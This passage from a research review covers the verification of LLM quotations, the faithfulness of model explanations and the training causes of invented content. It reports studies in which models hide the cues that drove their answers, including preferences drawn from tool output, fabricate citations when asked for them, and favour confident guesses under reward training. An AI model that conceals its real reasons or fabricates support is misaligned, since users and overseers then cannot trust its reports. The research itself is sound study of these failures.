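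An exact search can also miss real quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a check of 5.4 million quotations in a database of plants and animals. The search found 90.12% and missed about 536,000. For roughly 246,000 quotations, the model took its evidence from a field other than the one the software searched, so searching the wrong field could account for up to 46% of the failures. Other searches failed because the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash.

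Software can avoid some false alarms by allowing small differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions using excerpts from medical guidelines. The models had to support every claim with a verbatim quotation and name the section it came from. The software then looked for the quotation in that section and accepted three kinds of match:

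- an exact match, character for character
- a match after removing differences in capitals, spacing, dashes, reference marks and similar formatting
- a quotation with an ellipsis, if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the section in the right order

The matching rule can change the result considerably. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched exactly and 69.0% passed under the looser rules. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 99.5% and 100.0%.

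Allowing an ellipsis is risky because the missing words may be the important ones. "The kettle came … but it boils fast and feels solid" would pass the test even though it omits the late delivery.

### A second check for changed wording

Exact matching works even less well when the model is supposed to rephrase the source. In tests on financial reports, Wesslund and colleagues checked whether the subject and object of each extracted fact appeared in the text. Their software first searched for the exact wording in the five-sentence block that the model had read. If the search failed, an LLM judge checked whether the block contained the missing name or value in other words.

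For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Volvo's report, with the hand-made list of relations, the second check made a very large difference:

| Method | Subjects flagged as unsupported | Objects flagged as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 65.2% | 22.5% |
| Exact match, then LLM judge | 1.6% | 0.24% |

Many subjects failed the exact search because the model had replaced a pronoun or an implied subject with a name. A database entry based on "it increased its dividend", for example, has to name the company to be useful. Objects are more often amounts or dates, which a model can copy unchanged.

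It isn't always easy to tell a helpful replacement from an invention. In one of their definitions, Wesslund and colleagues count "The Group" as a hallucinated subject because the model inferred it and the sentence does not mention it. But the second check is partly meant to accept subjects that the model has made explicit, so the final rate depends on which inferences the judge accepts.

The researchers reviewed ten of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all ten, but a sample that small is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 72%. If 28% of the judge's acceptances were wrong, about 19% of the subjects would be unsupported instead of 1.6%. An error that large seems unlikely, because the researchers also examined entities flagged by the exact search and found that the vast majority were false alarms. But they do not report how many they examined, so the 1.6% figure remains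 uncertain.

Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026), in *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification*, used a three-step check on 82 interviews about privacy. They defined a hallucinated statement as one that adds information the transcript does not explicitly support. Their software first searched for the exact text. It then converted the generated quotation and the transcript segments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared them using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, with a threshold of 0.80 for a match. Human coders decided the cases the software could not settle.

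A similarity threshold allows paraphrase, but it may also allow a small change that reverses the meaning. For example, "two days late" and "two days early" share most of their words and concern the same subject. Numbers, negations and names therefore need a separate check even when similarity is high.

The study also had the model, Llama 3.1 8B, review its own output and remove unsupported themes and quotations. Adeseye and colleagues report that this lowered the hallucination rate from 22% to 9% for participants with little knowledge of privacy and from 2% to 1% for experts. They also tested ten compressed versions of the model, and in all 11 versions the rate was exactly 20 percentage points higher for non-experts than for experts before the review and exactly 8 points higher afterwards. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce such a regular pattern, so these figures are poor evidence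 of how much the review helps.

*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a scientific paper's contributions are new by comparing it with earlier work. If the system labels an earlier paper as refuting a claim of novelty but cannot verify the supporting quotation, it automatically changes the verdict to "cannot refute". This prevents an invented quotation from counting against a paper, but a faulty search for the quotation could make the system discard a correct objection.

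### Genuine quotations that support too little

Finding a quotation in the source doesn't show that it supports the code or claim attached to it. The check on facts in Wesslund and colleagues' study has the same problem, because it looks for the subject and the object separately. The nonsensical fact (Net cash, has_value, investing activities) would pass, since both phrases appear in the source sentence.

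Zhang and colleagues measured this gap for medical claims. An LLM judge decided whether the verbatim quotations attached to a claim supported all, part or none of it. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's answers, and the judge agreed closely with them (Cohen's kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
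|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of these models could copy text accurately, so checking whether quotations are verbatim would hardly distinguish GPT-5.4 from Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's quotations usually supported part of the claim. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it gave mentioned the aspirin and the risk, but not the twelfth week.

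When another model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough supporting text to raise the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had therefore mostly quoted too little, which is a less serious fault than inventing the details. It also wrote longer claims than GPT-5.4, but its quotations supported fewer of its claims even among claims of similar length. Explicitly instructing the models to support every point improved most models' results but did not close the gap.

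Checking a code requires a similar judgment. "The kettle came two days late" supports "late delivery", but not "dishonest seller", and whether it supports "poor service" depends on the codebook. The reviewer therefore has to compare the quotation with the code's definition.

An exact quotation can also mislead when the surrounding text is left out. Suppose another customer writes, "The box says it boils fast, but mine takes ten minutes." A model could quote "it boils fast" from this review to support a high quality score. A judge that sees only the score and the quotation would probably accept it. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study also saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to read the rest of the customer's sentence.

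## Explanations that do not report how the answer was reached

A model sometimes explains its answer even when the prompt rules that out. Mistral-7B did so when it labelled the story about the schoolboys and the Rangers for Halterman and Keith. After the label, "VIOLENT POLITICAL DEMONSTRATION", it added a paragraph headed "Explanation" and another headed "Note". The output ended just after it began another sentence with "Therefore".

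The model wrote the label before the explanation and the note, so neither can have influenced its choice. As a careful coder might, the model repeats the codebook's definition almost word for word in the explanation, and argues in the note that the event was not a riot because the crowd was not clashing with another group. The explanation could look the same whether the model applied the definition before writing the label or went by the word "demonstration" in the story and fitted the definition to its answer afterwards. Halterman and Keith's tests give some reason to doubt that it applied the definition, since the same model became less accurate when the definitions conflicted with the familiar meanings of the labels.

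### Plausible and faithful explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems, or how closely it resembles human reasoning, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Suppose the online shop's prompt includes the customer's account record, which has the tag "frequent complainer". The model returns a 2 for delivery, with the reason "The kettle came two days late." This reason is plausible, and the review supports it. But if the model would have returned a 4 without the tag, the reason is unfaithful because it omits the tag that lowered the score. Searching the review for invented quotations would not reveal this. The reason "This customer complains a lot" would be more faithful, and the shop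 would probably reject the score if it read that.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a stated step would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer really depends on the stated reasons.
- **Completeness:** the explanation includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
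- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets accepted standards, such as those of logic or law.

The reason about the late kettle fails the completeness condition. An explanation can leave out most of the computation and still be complete, as long as it includes the critical causes. Soundness fits less well among the four conditions, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still count all four as necessary.

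Researchers can occasionally compare a model's explanation with its computation. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table, which combined "something near 36" with "something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

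### Changing a cue that should not matter

Tracing a computation is laborious and requires access to the model's internals, so most researchers test explanations from the outside:

1. They ask the model for an answer and a reason.
2. They change a cue that should not affect the answer, such as the tag on the customer's account, and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, they check whether the reason mentions the cue.

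This approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers rearranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter. When that answer was wrong, they justified it in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

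In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The prompt contained a hint such as "the answer is C", which the models usually adopted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A short review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes that reasoning models report their reasoning more faithfully than other models do, but far from perfectly.

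#### Judges and irrelevant labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to six LLM judges. Each judge chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, and then swapped the labels. The shift in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text before and after the swap.

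| Judge and texts | Invented label | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, factual | 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual | 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, creative | educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o, factual | male or female author | 2 | 0% |

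A shift of 71 points means that swapping the dates reversed Claude 3 Haiku's verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs. None of its reasons mentioned the dates. This is strong evidence of unfaithful explanations, but the instructions told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge may have limited its reasons to those two criteria.

The mention rates are harder to interpret because they cover all reasons, including those for verdicts that the labels did not affect. Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons, which is enough to cover every pair behind its 32-point shift, but it may have mentioned them for other pairs instead. It also often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which hardly affected its verdicts. Some of those mentions may have been misleading, while in others it may have said that ethnicity was irrelevant.

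Teaching a model to mention cues more often would not necessarily make it more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, in which models chose the answer suggested by a cue only 41% to 71% of the time. In many of the other cases, the cue probably played no part, so mentioning it as a reason would have been unfaithful.

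#### Cues that arrive through tools

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 recent open-weight reasoning models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings (for example, liberal or conservative), either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Some prompts summarized the user's preference plainly, and others gave raw material from which the model had to infer it.

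The researchers measured how often the answer followed the preference (CFR) and, among those answers, how often the written reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it (VCR). The share of all answers that followed the preference without stating this is

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 30 of those, CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.6 and UAR is 0.2.

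All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool or when they had to infer it. Moving the preference from the user's message to a tool lowered VCR by 0.08 to 0.77, depending on the model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 0.07. A shop that lets its model look up customer records has a setup much like the tool condition.

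Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, because each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model had not committed to a side when it had no information about the user. The exact rates also depend on the LLM judge that read the reasoning. GPT-5.6-Luna counted more stated decisions than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for every model, but the main differences appeared with both judges.

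### When the verdict stays the same and the reason changes

A cue can also affect the explanation without affecting the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple looked for both effects in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), using a dataset of 1,000 summaries of texts on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries in pairs. In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries in a pair, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them to be ties and the other 92.

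The labels attributed a summary either to a language model or to traditional summarising software. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge saw no labels.
- **Truth:** the judge saw the labels designated as correct.
- **Flip:** the judge saw those labels the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the judge saw credible-looking badges that contained no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decided with flipped labels, then saw the true ones and could revise its verdict.

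"Truth" is an odd name where both summaries came from a language model, because the label for traditional software was then false. The labels should have been irrelevant in any case. If r is the verdict, X the texts and C the labels, a reliable judge satisfies

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

and the labels should not change the content of its explanation either.

To measure changes in the explanation, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They compared the meaning of its two explanations, x and y, using cosine similarity, and turned the result into a distance

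δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

which is 0 for identical explanations and has a maximum of 1. The average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations while keeping their verdicts.

These figures are suspiciously high. By this formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5. Two unrelated texts typically have a cosine near zero, which gives a distance of about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be closer than that. In a later experiment in the paper, the distance for the same basic prompt was only 0.13 to 0.18. The first results may use a different scale, so they are poor evidence of how much the explanations changed.

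Another measure was whether an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the opposite label. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most about 10% for the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a sign that labels shaped the reasons. But even for Mistral-7B, most explanations were closer to the opposite label, and it is hard to say how much the labels contributed without a comparable figure for the blind condition.

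#### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't give a verdict yet. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can no longer change. The scores determine the verdict, and the justification has to refer to the notes.

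The researchers compared this with a basic prompt and with one that told the judge to consider the same four criteria but did not lock any evidence. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's verdicts as ties, wins for summary 1 and wins for summary 2, in that order.

| Labels | Basic prompt | Criteria only | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 540 / 460 | 840 / 97 / 63 | 937 / 34 / 29 |
| True | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 925 / 39 / 36 |
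| Flipped | 0 / 800 / 200 | 210 / 683 / 107 | 923 / 39 / 38 |
| Placebo | 0 / 960 / 40 | 240 / 540 / 220 | 928 / 39 / 33 |

With locked evidence, the labels made almost no difference. The other four judges were similarly stable. When the judges saw the true labels after deciding with flipped ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the basic prompt, 76% to 82% with the criteria prompt, and 5% to 22% with locked evidence.

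Much of this stability comes from calling ties, which was usually the right answer for these pairs. A judge that called every pair a tie would look even more stable, so the results don't show whether the locked-evidence judge can still recognise a clearly better summary. The basic prompt is also a doubtful comparison. Its template lists "Tie" as a permitted verdict, but no judge chose it in the blind condition, and the paper elsewhere describes that prompt as unable to abstain.

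The criteria prompt is a fairer comparison, because judges did call ties with it. They called 710 to 840 ties per 1,000 pairs without labels, but only 76 to 215 with true labels. With locked evidence, they called 824 to 937 without labels and 825 to 925 with true labels. Locking the evidence therefore seems to help beyond just allowing ties.

The labels' effect on the judges is less clear. If a judge favoured whichever summary had the language-model label, flipping the labels should have reversed its preference. But with the basic prompt, all five judges chose summary 1 more often with either set of labels than with none. Simply having labels may have changed their behaviour, or the true and flipped conditions may have differed less than their names suggest.

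Two further experiments added redundant padding to one summary or made its tone more confident. Among pairs with unchanged verdicts, the explanations changed by 0.13 to 0.18 with the basic prompt, 0.22 to 0.28 with the criteria prompt and 0.08 to 0.11 with locked evidence. Some change is legitimate, since a judge may reasonably remark that a padded summary is repetitive. But the explanations changed more with the criteria prompt than with the basic one, so asking a judge to reason through a rubric does not guarantee more stable explanations.

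Notes written before the verdict can influence it, unlike the paragraphs that Mistral-7B added after its label. The labels may still influence the notes, because the template shows them while the judge writes. Tapwal and colleagues reported no confidence intervals and didn't measure the extra resources needed to judge in several steps.

### Deleting the sentences that supposedly mattered

If a model's score depends on certain sentences, deleting them should change the score. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran this test on transcripts of elementary school mathematics lessons. Models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment on a scale of 1 to 7.

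The researchers compared two ways of finding influential sentences. Nine language models each picked ten sentences as the most influential. For eight smaller models, such as BERT, that the researchers had trained on the ratings, they used SHAP, which estimates each sentence's contribution by comparing the scores for many combinations of sentences. They then deleted the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the segment. The average change per deletion is (f(x) − f(x₁₀))/10, where f(x) is the original score and f(x₁₀) is the score after ten deletions. The table shows the total change for six models, with deletions of random sentences of similar length for comparison. Positive numbers mean that the score fell.

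| Model | Source of the ten sentences | Change after deleting them | Change after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model's own choice | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model's own choice | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | the model's own choice | 0.03 | 0.02 |

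Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' selections, but the averages alone hardly support this. Across all the models tested, the mean total change was 0.18 for SHAP and 0.17 for the language models, and Qwen3 235B had the largest change of all. One argument for SHAP is that the trained models' scores tended to vary less between segments, so a change of the same size means more for them. The averages can also hide large effects, because a deletion that raises the score offsets one that lowers it.

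The researchers also tested each type of model by deleting sentences that the other method had selected. Deleting sentences chosen by a language model affected the trained models much less than deleting those chosen by SHAP. But deleting SHAP's top sentence often caused a large immediate change in a language model's score. The first result is weak evidence about whether language models can explain themselves, since a sentence that matters to Qwen3 need not matter to BERT. On average, the two methods shared only one or two of their ten sentences.

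The language models in this study returned only sentence numbers, without written reasons, and some returned too many or too few even after retries. The study therefore tests only whether a model can point to the evidence it used, which is one part of what a written explanation does. Deleting lines from a conversation can also make the remaining lines hard to follow, which may change the score even if the model did not rely on the deleted lines.

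AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used SHAP to measure how features of financial data affected four small models' predictions, then compared the results with the models' written statements. The models predicted outcomes such as bankruptcy and stated whether each feature, such as a measure of profit, would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. When the models had to add a brief explanation, their statements agreed with the measured effects for 29% to 57% of the features, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 33%. But the prompt asked about each feature's impact on "the classification task", not on the model's own predictions, so a model could have given a sensible answer about bankruptcy in general and still have been wrong about its own predictions.

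### How much credit an explanation deserves

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes that models used to explain human decisions, such as why a customer chose one kettle over another, be credited only for what the evidence supports. A model that predicts choices well deserves credit for prediction, and one that gives convincing reasons deserves credit for generating rationales. A model deserves credit for explanation only if there is evidence that its account captures what produced the decision.

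Wang mainly argues that a system could predict the choice first, then write a story to fit it, and so do well in many evaluations without explaining anything. To rule this out, researchers should specify what they want to explain, such as whether the customer paid attention to the price. They should also compare the model's account with that of a rival system given only the outcome. If the rival's reasons are just as convincing and useful for prediction, those qualities are not evidence that the model's account explains the choice.

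Barez and colleagues take a similar position on models' accounts of their own answers. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning, and 21.7% of them relied on it as an account of what the model was doing. Barez and colleagues want authors to test such claims and report the results, but still consider written reasoning useful for communication and monitoring.

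Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models' explanations are faithful, but they think the current tests suit such explanations badly, for three reasons:

- **Randomness:** a model can give different answers and explanations when the prompt has not changed at all.
- **Sensitivity to wording:** removing a comma can change an answer, so a change after an edit doesn't prove that the edited content mattered.
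- **Outside knowledge:** a model may keep its answer after a deletion because it can guess the answer without the deleted text.

These objections are more serious for some experiments than for others. Random variation can't easily explain a 71-point shift towards texts with a recent date, and Bueno and colleagues controlled for general disruption by deleting random sentences. Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem for the measure of changed explanations in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, since any added words might change how a judge phrases its reasons. Barez and colleagues cite a related warning from Zaman and Srivastava that tests of whether a model mentions a hint can overstate unfaithfulness, but they reply that even moderate unfaithfulness is dangerous.

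Herrewijnen and colleagues would also like researchers to ask whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis and check each one. But Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to cue tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The tests work only on models that fall for the cue, so they detect less as models become harder to mislead. Mayne and colleagues therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question.

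For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the second model's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An increase in accuracy from 70% to 79% gives 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

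Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. They helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%.

A convincing explanation from any source might help an observer, so the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family.

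| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than an outsider's, which suggests that they contain some information about how it decides. But an outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't depend on information that only the model has about itself. This comparison is close to the one Wang recommends, and it supports giving a model's own explanations only slightly more credit than an outsider's.

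All five predicting models made the wrong prediction for between 5% and 15% of explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

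People may benefit less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The LLM judges in the same study gained about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the judge, so results from LLM judges may not carry over to people.

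Models that check other models' answers can also be misled by an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation accompanied them. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible one, and 10% of the time after seeing an empty one that gave no support for the answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that judges can be similarly swayed by a note about the work they are checking. A note asserting that a problem was present affected the verdict far more than one that only asked the judge to check for it.

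## Why models add things

When Halterman and Keith told Mistral-7B to use only the provided labels, it still added an explanation almost every time. Such additions could come from how developers train models, how people score them, and how people word their requests. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) followed by rewards.

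### Patterns in the training text

In text written by people, a rating rarely appears on its own. A customer who gives a kettle four stars usually explains why, and a review form with fields for quality and delivery may also have one for value for money or the seller. A model trained on many such pages probably learns this pattern, so after "delivery: 2" it is likely to add a reason or a trustworthiness score, even if nobody asked for one.

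Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why a base model can get the form of a statement right and its content wrong. They relate writing valid statements to the easier task of recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Let m be the share of statements the model would misclassify if its own probabilities had to separate the two, on an even mix of both. Then

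error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model always answers with a date. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so m is close to 1/2, |V|/|E| is 1/364, and nearly every answer will be wrong. But every answer will look like a birthday, because the model has seen the format of birthdays many times.

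The invented complaint about the lid is similar. Summaries of reviews often include the phrase "The customer complains that", and a complaint has to follow it. The theorem applies less well here because it concerns facts that a model recalls from training. The kettle review was in the prompt, so the model could have used a real complaint.

More direct evidence comes from *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that extracts data from medical studies. It reports that models fine-tuned on randomised controlled trials invented details typical of a trial when given other kinds of study. This is what we would expect if models add things because of patterns they learned in training, but it is only suggestive. The review also reports that models given no task-specific examples made up numbers of participants, so fine-tuning may not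 have been necessary for models to invent details.

#### Answering in the requested form

Post-training can also teach a model to produce whatever a request calls for, even when it doesn't have the content. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this with 900 questions about American federal case law, science and medicine. The study compared four training stages of each of three open-weight model families. Every version answered every question with four different prompts. The table shows the share of answers that contained at least one citation, over all four prompts.

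| Training stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| After preference training | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Final release | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models were rewarded for answers that people prefer. Models therefore seem to learn much of the habit of citing sources from examples alone. If other models wrote some of the examples, the examples may also pass on those models' preferences.

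The strongest evidence comes from changing only the prompt. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if at least one citation did not exist or did not support the claim. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. When the prompt instead asked for a long answer and didn't mention sources, the rate was 28.4 percentage points lower than with the request for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result. (This gap was 12.6 points in the analysis as Naboulsi had registered it, before a correction to the citation checks.)

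Asking for citations lowered fabrication from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three original base models. The drop doesn't show that these models are more careful, because they rarely cited anything, and a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later fabricated more when asked for citations.

This is experimental evidence that asking for an item can make a post-trained model invent it. Naboulsi suspected that rewards were responsible but concludes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the result equally well. Instruction-following could also explain why GPT-5.5 completed every required form in PhantomFill, and differences in training could explain why Claude Opus 4.8 usually didn't. But following instructions doesn't explain additions that nobody requested.

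### Rewards for longer and fuller answers

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, or sometimes other models, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward score.

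Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training, in which an answer y to a prompt has probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to it. Suppose the starting model returns three bare scores for the kettle 90% of the time and adds a reason 10% of the time. Even if raters never ask for reasons, they prefer the version with a reason 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a reason by e², or about 7.4, so the new model adds one in 45% of its answers.

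#### Recent measurements of length bias

Reward models no longer all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wordy correct answer of about 477 and an incorrect answer of about 184. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy.

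All five models showed a length bias, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length, yet often picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

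The researchers corrected the bias inside the reward models. They averaged each model's internal activations for wordy and for concise answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

This considerably reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

Features other than length also affect reward scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considers the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. More importantly for data extraction, all five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included "I'm not entirely sure". Training with such a reward could make a model more likely to enter a definite value where "insufficient evidence" would be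 more accurate.

#### When a correction moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues show that penalising length can have side effects. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that fell in proportion to the number of tokens in the answer. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused these effects.

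They also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind. None came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. To show this, researchers would have to examine the answers a model writes after training with the corrected reward, and track several features at once. In a labelling task, for example, a model may still invent just as many values after a correction that shortens its explanations.

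Experiments provide evidence that reward models have length biases and that changing the reward changes a model's answers. These experiments did not count unrequested reasons or dimensions, so they only suggest a link between the reward and these additions. Length bias also can't explain why a model adds trustworthiness in particular, since many other dimensions would make the answer just as long.

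### Scoring that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most tests mark "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Suppose a model has to label a customer's mood and its best guess has a 40% chance of being right. The table gives the expected score under three rules, each of which awards 1 point for a correct label.

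| Cost of a wrong label | Expected score for guessing | Score for "insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 − 1.80 = −1.40 | 0 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and no answer scores 0, guessing with a chance p of being right raises the expected score when p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty for errors, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

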